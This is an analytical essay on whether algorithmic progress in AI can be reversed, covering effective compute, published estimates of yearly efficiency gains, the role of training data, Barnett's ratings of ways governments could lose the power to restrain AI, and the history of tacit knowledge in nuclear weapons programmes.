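# Why Algorithmic Progress in AI Is Hard to Reverse, and What That Means for Governing Capability Growth

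## The argument that discoveries stay while machines can be removed

Artificial intelligence systems have become more capable for two broad reasons. Companies have bought more chips to train them on, and researchers have found better ways to use those chips. The second is called *algorithmic progress*, which means any improvement in methods or data that gives the same capability for less computation, or more capability for the same computation. A government that wants to slow AI down can confiscate chips, unplug them or forbid their sale, but it has no comparable way to make researchers forget what they have learned. Many writers on AI governance conclude that algorithmic progress is a ratchet, able to advance or stop but not reverse, and that a limit on hardware alone will therefore hold AI back less and less over time.

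### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A developer needs chips, data, methods and skilled people to build one. The chips are processors designed for AI work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a single model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them running together. The data come largely from the public internet. The methods include the design of the model and the procedure for training it. The skilled people include engineers, who choose among the methods and get them to work at scale, and others who write example answers or grade the model's attempts.

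The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a good example of a discovery. Its inventors published it in 2017. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the inventors used about as much data and computing as had been available before. The new design let developers turn data and computing into capability more efficiently.

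Training begins with a network containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer's chips adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of times the developer reuses the data.

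A trained model's weights are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. The weights of the largest openly downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett notes that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can also run on only a few. Weights and discoveries are both hard to get rid of because both are information, but a discovery reduces the compute needed to train every later model, while a copied weight file provides only one model.

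### Effective compute

Researchers compare hardware with methods on one scale, using training compute (*C*) and compute efficiency (*A*). Compute efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, as in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). A common choice for the fixed level is a given pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Cunningham and colleagues use the loss that OpenAI's GPT-2 reached in 2019, and by that measure *A* had risen about 700-fold by 2026.

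If *A* is set to 1 in a year when a certain capability takes 10^25 operations, and better methods reduce the requirement to 10^24 a few years later, *A* rises to 10. A developer who uses *C* operations with the new methods then gets the same result as 10 × *C* operations with the old ones. The product *A* × *C*, called effective compute, is therefore the size of the training run measured in starting-year operations.

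A legal threshold written in plain FLOP measures *C* but not *A*. In October 2023, a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A few months later, Sastry and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public model above that threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were still below it, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Those models can do many things that no 2023 model could.

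The formula multiplies *A* by *C*, which makes sense only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Some methods help little or not at all in small runs and help more as compute grows, so for these scale-dependent innovations *A* itself depends on *C*. Cunningham and colleagues say that a fuller accounting would have to allow for this. If much of *A* depends on scale, a government that removes hardware also removes some of the efficiency.

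### The argument in steps

Writers on the subject seldom set the whole argument out at once. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Much of the growth in AI capability comes from algorithmic discoveries.
2. Nobody can remove a discovery once somebody has made it.
3. People can destroy hardware, switch it off or decline to replace it.
4. Each discovery therefore lasts, and it lowers the amount of hardware that a given capability requires.
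5. AI systems that do AI research make discoveries come faster.
6. Governments must therefore act before the discoveries arrive, or else control something other than ideas.

Step 1 is a quantitative claim. The research group Epoch AI tests it by combining the trend in model capabilities with data on how much compute each model used, then estimating statistically how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more compute. If most of it came from compute, the argument would still hold but would be less urgent, because limits on hardware would stay effective for much longer.

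The classic statement of step 2 comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way to put them back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He makes two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that people will remember a discovery, especially after they have seen what it can do. The second is that if they did forget it, they would rediscover it as soon as they resumed research in the field. His model case is nuclear weapons. He allows one exception, technological regress, in which a society declines so far that it loses abilities it once had.

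The strongest evidence for step 3 is how concentrated the chip industry is. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes ending new production as simple because, it estimates, inspectors would need to watch only a small number of key suppliers. Chips that buyers already own are harder to control. For these, Barnett describes a last resort in which states disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power is off. These measures would be expensive and politically painful, but they are physically possible, which is the only claim in step 3.

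Step 4 follows from steps 1 and 2 and the definition of *A*. Its practical effect is clearest with hidden hardware. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes *E* units of effective compute, and that somebody has enough undiscovered chips to perform *H* operations. They fall short of the capability only while *A* × *H* is less than *E*. The limit on how much hidden computing inspectors can safely miss is therefore *E* divided by *A*, and every doubling of *A* halves it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes the same point: "whatever compute escapes a given effort at restraint becomes increasingly potent", at least for people with access to the best algorithms. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors would have to monitor more hardware over time or monitor a lot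 of it from the start. Barnett considers the end of this trend, when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and thinks that governance through compute would probably be infeasible by then.

Step 5 adds speed. Scher and Thiergart observe that algorithmic work is mostly ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early, and that a better training method can go straight into the next training run, whereas a new factory takes years. There are signs that this has begun. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which AP (2026) summarised as finding that development was moving at around twice the pace of a year before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate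 other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that a rival could use its ideas without having its machines.

Step 5 of the argument requires much less than what Cunningham and colleagues call "self-sustaining acceleration", which is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. If AI assistance only doubles the rate at which *A* grows, a hardware limit loses its effect in half the time.

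Step 6 moves from facts to what governments must do, so it needs the additional premise that somebody will have good reason to restrain AI. Barnett and Carlsmith both address this by asking governments only to keep the *option* of restraint, in case stronger evidence of danger turns up. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous enough to stop today can still accept this version of the argument.

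Writers who accept the argument up to this step disagree about whether to restrict research, hardware or both. *Why a research ban?*, another page in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes to outlaw research into more efficient algorithms before it succeeds. It grants that no law can stop a scientist from thinking in private, but guesses, without giving data, that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations. Other proposals concentrate on hardware, and some try to do both. Barnett's plan caps training compute and also restricts research, because he doubts that a cap alone would hold AI back for more than a few months. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) reports that only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. It warns against taking this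 as proof that algorithmic progress can't be managed, and recommends combining caps with legal measures.

### Three senses of reversal

The word "remove" causes a good deal of confusion about step 2. When people talk about reversing a technology, they may mean that it has been *forgotten*, so that nobody knows it any more. They may mean *loss of skill*, where people know of the technology, and may even have the papers that describe it, but could not make it work even with the materials. Or they may mean *disuse*, where people can make it work but do not.

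Leaded petrol shows why the difference between disuse and forgetting matters. For decades, refiners added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Lead is poisonous, and governments eventually banned it from fuel for road cars. Motorists can no longer buy leaded petrol at ordinary filling stations, so its use in cars has ended almost completely. But the chemistry is still known, and manufacturers still have the skill because they put lead in fuel for small piston aircraft. The ban restricts what refineries produce and filling stations sell, and it has to stay in force because refiners would know how to start again.

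For the six-step argument to work, AI methods need to resemble leaded petrol in just these respects: hard to forget, and hard to lose the skill of. Disuse can be as easy as you like. In fact step 6 depends on disuse being achievable, because if nobody could ever keep a known technology out of use, there would be nothing left for a government to do once a discovery was out. So a person who says that the genie will not go back into the bottle, and concludes that regulation is futile, has reached the opposite of what the argument supports. (Leaded petrol was an easy case in other ways. It had substitutes, and no country feared that a rival would overtake it by burning more of the stuff.)

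Taking away chips causes AI training methods to fall into disuse. Engineers without chips cannot train a large model, but they keep their skills, and the old methods will work again once they have chips. Bostrom's technological regress differs because the ability itself is lost.

### Barnett's ratings

Barnett has examined more closely than most which losses a government could undo. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. His paper lists fifteen ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI and gives each of them one of three ratings.

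| Barnett's rating | Ways of losing the power to restrain AI |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms, and gains from running models for longer; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked new chip production; training spread over many small clusters; failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
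| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett gives no scoring rule, so the labels have to be interpreted from his remarks on the cases. "Almost impossible" seems to cover losses for which he has no adequate remedy to offer. For instance, the developer of a dangerous model could delete it but could not prove to a rival state that no copy survived. "Difficult" covers losses with a very demanding remedy. A government could recover chips from hidden facilities, for example, if it had enough political support. Most of the "reversible" items are decisions that people could change. States that refuse inspections today might accept them if they came to see inspections as the way to avoid a race to catastrophe, and Barnett recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed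 to intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

Two neighbouring items closely fit the six-step argument. The failure of research restrictions is "difficult" to reverse, while the algorithmic progress it would allow is "almost impossible" to reverse. A government can bring back a lapsed ban, but it cannot undo the discoveries researchers made in the meantime.

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, without a panel of raters or measurements to support them, and the labels are not entirely consistent. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult", but also writes that widespread proliferation of hardware "might be effectively irreversible". He argues that algorithmic progress is fast and undermines limits on compute, but he assumes without argument, as most writers do, that people cannot lose the knowledge. He therefore states step 2 clearly but provides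 no independent evidence for it.

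## How much of AI's advance comes from better algorithms

Step 1 of the argument is that much of the growth in AI capability comes from algorithmic discoveries. A new model's test scores don't show how much, because developers usually change their methods and their training compute at the same time. Researchers have to calculate the two effects separately, and by most of their estimates, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. These estimates also count better training data as algorithmic progress, which matters for step 2 because datasets, unlike ideas, can be deleted.

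### Separating methods from compute

The calculation is easiest for a company that knows its own training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how he guesses AI companies do it, using invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with newer methods and 3 × 10^25 operations. For its 2025 methods the company has a scaling curve, which is a line fitted through runs of several sizes that predicts how good a model those methods would produce at any amount of compute. According to the curve, the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. The new methods needed 3 × 10^25, so compute efficiency, *A*, has risen about 3.3-fold. Compute also tripled, so effective compute grew tenfold, and the methods account for slightly more than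 half of that growth. (The result comes out somewhat high if the new methods work better in larger runs.)

Outsiders seldom have a company's scaling curves. They collect published models of different dates and sizes and fit one formula to all of them. A common starting point is

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

where L is the model's loss, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. L₀ is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text exactly, and the other letters are constants to be estimated. To allow for better methods, researchers multiply N and D by factors that grow by a fixed percentage every year, so that a model from 2020 counts as if it were larger than a model of the same size from 2015. They then look for the growth rates that best match the recorded losses and convert them into compute saved.

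In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated the rate of algorithmic progress in models from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, where Barnett works, calls theirs the canonical paper on the subject and reports its estimate as about 3-fold a year. That figure is now outdated because it covers only pretraining and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length.

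Later work uses test scores in place of loss, which includes the gains from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. But any one benchmark is useful only for a short time, because it can't rank weak models that all score near zero or strong ones that all score near 100 percent. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined about 40 benchmarks into a single scale covering some 200 models. They gave each model a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, much as chess players and puzzles can both be rated. After allowing for the growth in training compute, they estimated the gain from better software at about 6-fold a year.

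*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also reports a more direct check in an appendix, which looks for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because so few models qualify. The appendix also estimates how much capability improved at a fixed amount of compute. The median was 0.4 units a year on the paper's capability scale, compared with about 0.6 for the frontier as a whole. Taken at face value, this means two-thirds of the frontier's progress would have happened with no growth in compute, but the individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year.

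Cunningham and colleagues use a 700-fold gain, measured by GPT-2's loss, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year. This rate is low partly because GPT-2 was a small model and the measure ignores everything after pretraining.

To work out how much of the advance came from algorithms (step 1), we also need the growth rate of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute grows about 5-fold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and algorithmic efficiency 2-fold to 6-fold. Because the two factors multiply, we compare them in doublings. A 5-fold rise in compute is 2.3 doublings and a 3-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency is 1.6, so algorithms supply 1.6 of the 3.9 doublings of effective compute each year, or 41 percent. The table gives the same calculation for the other estimates.

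| Estimate | Years covered | Level held fixed | Yearly gain in *A* | Share of growth in effective compute, if compute grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | GPT-2's pretraining loss | 2.5× | 37% |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pretraining performance | 3× | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to November 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 53% |
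| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Capability, including post-training | 16× to 60× | 63% to 72% |

If "much" means a third or more, Step 1 holds for every estimate in the table. If "much" means "most", whether Step 1 holds depends on which estimate one accepts. The estimate also greatly affects how long a limit on hardware would last. Over five years, the amount of hidden computing that inspectors could safely miss would shrink about 240-fold if algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, and nearly 7,800-fold if it grew sixfold a year.

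### Why the estimates are so far apart

MIRI's figure is the outlier, and it measures something slightly different. MIRI fits a line through the most compute-efficient models of their time to estimate how fast the compute needed to *match* an existing capability falls. This is catch-up progress, which is easier than reaching a capability first. A follower can train on a stronger model's answers (distillation), and the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted in the follower's total. Later models are also more likely to have had benchmark questions in their training data, or to have been trained specifically to do well on the benchmarks. Models that reason at length also use extra compute for each answer, which isn't counted as training compute.

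So 60-fold a year is probably far too high an estimate of how fast the leading companies' methods improve, but it may still be the more relevant kind of number for step 4. Someone training a dangerous model on hidden chips after the leaders had stopped would be a follower, and would have the same advantages as long as there were strong models to copy from.

Some of the spread reflects real change over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trend lines for four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of them. The best fit was one trend for ordinary models and another, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models. The three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that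 models must solve in five attempts without outside tools, showed no acceleration. These capability trends don't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, but they are a reason to distrust a rate estimated from data that stop in 2023.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, argues that three well-known figures, all around 3-fold or 4-fold a year, describe different things. The first is the 2024 estimate for training. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. The third is for the cost of *using* a model of a given quality, which has fallen largely because developers distil big models into small ones.

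The essay objects that Amodei's figure probably counts some gains twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60 percent of the time. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then find a way to get back to 60. Within the company this looks like a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency, but overall the company has just bought more chips and uses them as well as before. An analyst who credits it with both the extra chips and the 1.5-fold gain has counted the same compute twice. The author says he is no expert and has never trained a language model, so his guesses about Amodei's reasoning don't deserve much weight, but the accounting problem is real regardless of his expertise.

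The deepest disagreement is over whether there has been a steady stream of discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tried to reconstruct the 2024 estimate, which implies a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, from individual innovations. At 2023 compute levels, 72 percent of the gain they measured (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer. Most of the remainder came from correcting the balance between model size and training data, a change known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it. Both changes help more in larger training runs, so an analyst who fits a smooth yearly rate will record new progress whenever developers scale up, even if nobody has made a new discovery.

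If that's right, step 1 rests on a few big discoveries and many small ones. The essay on LLM progress, which draws on the same paper, puts the total gain from changes to the core learning method since 2018, beyond the Transformer and Chinchilla, at less than 10-fold, or about 30 percent a year, though this is a guess. New discoveries would then erode a hardware limit more slowly than the headline figures suggest. But the two largest discoveries have been public for years, so nobody could now restrain them at the source.

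Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. It also reports that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by close to a factor of ten, so agreement between two published rates is only weak evidence that either is accurate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

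AI companies know how much compute they used to train their models, but outsiders mostly have to guess. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said some of the models had used well below that amount.

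An analyst who overestimates the compute used to train a model will credit too little of its capability to methods. If outsiders have overestimated the compute in Anthropic's training runs for years, the rates for *A* above are too low, at least for Anthropic's models.

In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that a statement about "most" models is consistent with Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic also has a reason to advertise its efficiency, which McCandlish believes is better than its competitors'. But he was arguing for a lower legal threshold of 10^25 operations, and he expected it to catch more of Anthropic's models than of most other developers'. This suggests he wasn't only trying to make the company look good. He also described compute as an essential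 foundation for AI research, so the claim that algorithms dominated recent growth doesn't mean that hardware has stopped mattering.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI disclosed figures on pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the log-perplexities of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. He regards a model's ability to predict text as the source of the intelligence that other techniques then harness. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, and log-perplexity is its logarithm. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a later model, which began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the number of options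 fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the later model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model, so the steeper line doesn't depend on it.

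If the models all lay on one scaling curve and loss fell seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute would have to be growing more than seven times as fast. This is because each further drop of the same size requires a larger multiple of effective compute as loss approaches its minimum, L₀. But the series records only each model's loss, not the compute that went into it. Loss falls when a developer uses better methods or more chips, so the acceleration is evidence about effective compute (*A* × *C*), not about *A* alone.

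*gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, as people in the industry widely knew. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then do several larger training runs in quick succession because it had accumulated hardware it hadn't been able to use. gw doesn't claim to have proved this account but calls it the null hypothesis to beat, which seems fair. The data points fit it too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the 0.76 model in 2026, loss fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year. The recent rate is about three times that average, which is still fast but much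 less dramatic than seven times.

Anthropic's figures are a partial check, since Anthropic had no reason to stall and recover on OpenAI's schedule. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's series runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model has a sharply lower loss. One model is weak evidence of a new trend, but a sudden improvement at a second company makes it harder to attribute everything to OpenAI's earlier troubles.

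The measurement itself is also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so losses before and after the change aren't comparable without a correction. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have made one. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and the company admits that the sample is small. Training on more code could improve a model's results on such a test more than its performance elsewhere. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

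Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss many capability gains. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how common this is, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, capability rose over time at 52 percent of the speed of the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a chart of loss would miss about half of recent progress, and OpenAI's plateau from 2023 to 2025 was only in pretraining.

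### Better ideas or better data

Better data and better ideas both let a developer do more with the same chips, but step 2 requires separating their effects. Patel and Han (2026) did this experimentally for small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the latest was that of OLMo-2, an open research model. The earliest text collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens (word pieces) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Recent collections are drawn from the whole web and filtered with much more sophisticated methods, such as training a program to predict which pages will make a model better. Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipes and collections,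 using up to 10^19 operations for each model. Because the models had learned from different text, their losses couldn't be compared, so Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

At the largest size, better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient since 2019, and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two effects hardly interacted. Adding them together explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so a developer could get most of the benefit of either one without the other. Combined, they made training about 44 times more efficient in six years, slightly less than doubling efficiency each year. Data accounted for about two-thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

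A comparison of two real models gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Nanochat, a small open model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how the 600-fold difference might break down: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the machines, and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to the right total, so they illustrate the idea but don't confirm it.

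Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models was unimportant. They think its main benefit was making very large training runs possible. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips sit idle waiting for one another. Many of the best-known innovations solve these problems, so experiments with small models can't measure their value. Data quality may also matter less at large scale. A small model has limited capacity and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from nearly everything. A developer who filters too strictly will also have to repeat the same text many times, which makes the model worse. Frontier models use millions of times more compute than the models in these experiments, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 shouldn't be applied to them directly. It does show that the data share can be large, and Epoch AI suggests that most of what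 people call algorithmic progress might be due to data quality.

A dataset is a file that its owner can withhold or delete. If no copy survives, the efficiency that depended on it is lost until somebody builds another dataset. On the reading of Patel and Han's numbers most favourable to a government, *A* would fall from 44 to 3.7 if every text collection made since 2019 disappeared and nobody could replace them. The amount of hidden computing that inspectors could safely miss would then rise 12-fold. On this reading, only a third of the progress, measured logarithmically, is permanent in the way that step 2 requires.

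The real figure must be higher than a third even for these small models. The datasets in the experiment are public, and people all over the world have downloaded them, so recalling them would be about as hard as recalling published weights. Much of their value also lies in knowing how to make them. Someone who has learned to train a filter on the pages that help a model most can apply it to a new scrape of the web. If they lost the original dataset, they would need time and money to replace it, but they would still know the method.

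Private data are easier to lose. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on answers and demonstrations written by human experts. They also build training environments, collections of automatically checked tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. Few people outside a company have copies of either. Companies also train weaker models on text written by a strong one, and making more of that text requires access to the strong model. All these data are used mainly in post-training, which Patel and Han didn't test and which may account for half of recent progress. Nobody has published how much of that half comes from data and how much from methods. If a government made a company delete its expert answers and practice tasks, the company would lose real capability in its next model until it had commissioned replacements.

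## Whether knowledge of a technology can be lost

Deleting a dataset doesn't erase what a company's researchers learned by building it. The first half of step 2 states the general rule that people will not forget a discovery once they have made it. Modern AI is too young to test this rule, because nobody has yet stopped working on AI for long. Nuclear weapons, Bostrom's model case, are old enough, and their history supports the rule less well than most people assume.

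### Schell on the permanence of the bomb

The journalist Jonathan Schell gave the rule one of its best-known forms in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which describes what a full-scale nuclear war would do to humanity. He regarded the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons as "transformative and permanent", in the words of a review in The New Republic, and concluded that humanity could survive only with a new kind of politics.

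In *The Abolition* (1984), Schell argued that nuclear disarmament could work even though countries that dismantled their bombs would still know how to build more. That knowledge could deter them from cheating, because a country that secretly rearmed would have to expect its rivals to do the same. He thought the agreement would hold without a world police force because each country would know "that a breakdown of the agreement would be to no one's advantage". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books quoted that passage but was unimpressed, and summed up the plan as "agree to agree".

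Schell's scheme requires countries to keep the ability to build bombs, not just the documents. If that ability fades faster in some countries than in others, the threat of rearmament becomes an unreliable deterrent.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the ability to build nuclear weapons could fade. (MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.) Their argument starts from a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not put fully into words, and perhaps could not. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain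 how, and they teach their children by running alongside.

MacKenzie and Spinardi agree with Schell that if enough people hold copies of explicit knowledge, only a social catastrophe could destroy it. But tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice, so it can die out if practice stops for long enough, which they suggest is two generations. After that, people who wanted a bomb would still have the diagrams and perhaps some old bombs to take apart, but they would have to reinvent everything the diagrams left out. This need not be any easier than inventing it the first time.

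The physicists who founded the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943 expected the diagrams to leave out very little. Eugene Wigner told a colleague that building a bomb would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical problems that the founders had barely considered, such as how to cast high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

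The engineers might have written everything down after that first attempt. To find out, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer models of an exploding warhead with as many as a million lines of code, but they said the models still left out major pieces of the physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured explosion came within 25 percent of it. Experienced designers relied on judgment to decide when to trust the model. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and by one estimate the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft and found that he couldn't.

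The designers had a motive to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, because their judgment depended on test explosions and governments were discussing a ban on testing. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most to gain from saying that the programs were enough. A better reason to doubt the designers' claims is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly tuned warheads. A country starting again would probably build a simple, heavy bomb, which tolerates more error.

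### Later bomb programmes

If diagrams were enough, countries that had them should have built the bomb quickly. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic explosion | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
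| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 3 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | none known by 1995 |

The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it. According to Yuli Khariton, who led the work, they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had a further advantage, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. Their explosive castings also shrank unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and needed several years to master it.

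The table overstates how hard the design work was, because every country in it also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and most had much smaller budgets than the Americans. Producing the material took far more money and people than designing the weapon. The first tests by countries after the United States all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede is evidence against a strong version of their view. The last column also supports their opponents, since three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the Americans had.

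These dates therefore support the common reply that recovery is quicker than first invention for the second step of building a nuclear arsenal, but not for the first. The other, stronger reply is that people would still know the bomb works even if every designer died. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a modest research project into a national priority. The Americans had also revealed which materials worked, so the Soviet team could concentrate on plutonium before uranium.

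MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this, along with two further limits on their argument. People can learn some of the necessary skills elsewhere, such as in the nuclear power industry or by making armour-piercing shells. There may also be a crude way to build a bomb that nobody has tried, because every known programme wanted a proper arsenal. The weapons designer Theodore Taylor argued that two steel mixing bowls soldered together could serve as a component, though he later put his name to a more cautious assessment.

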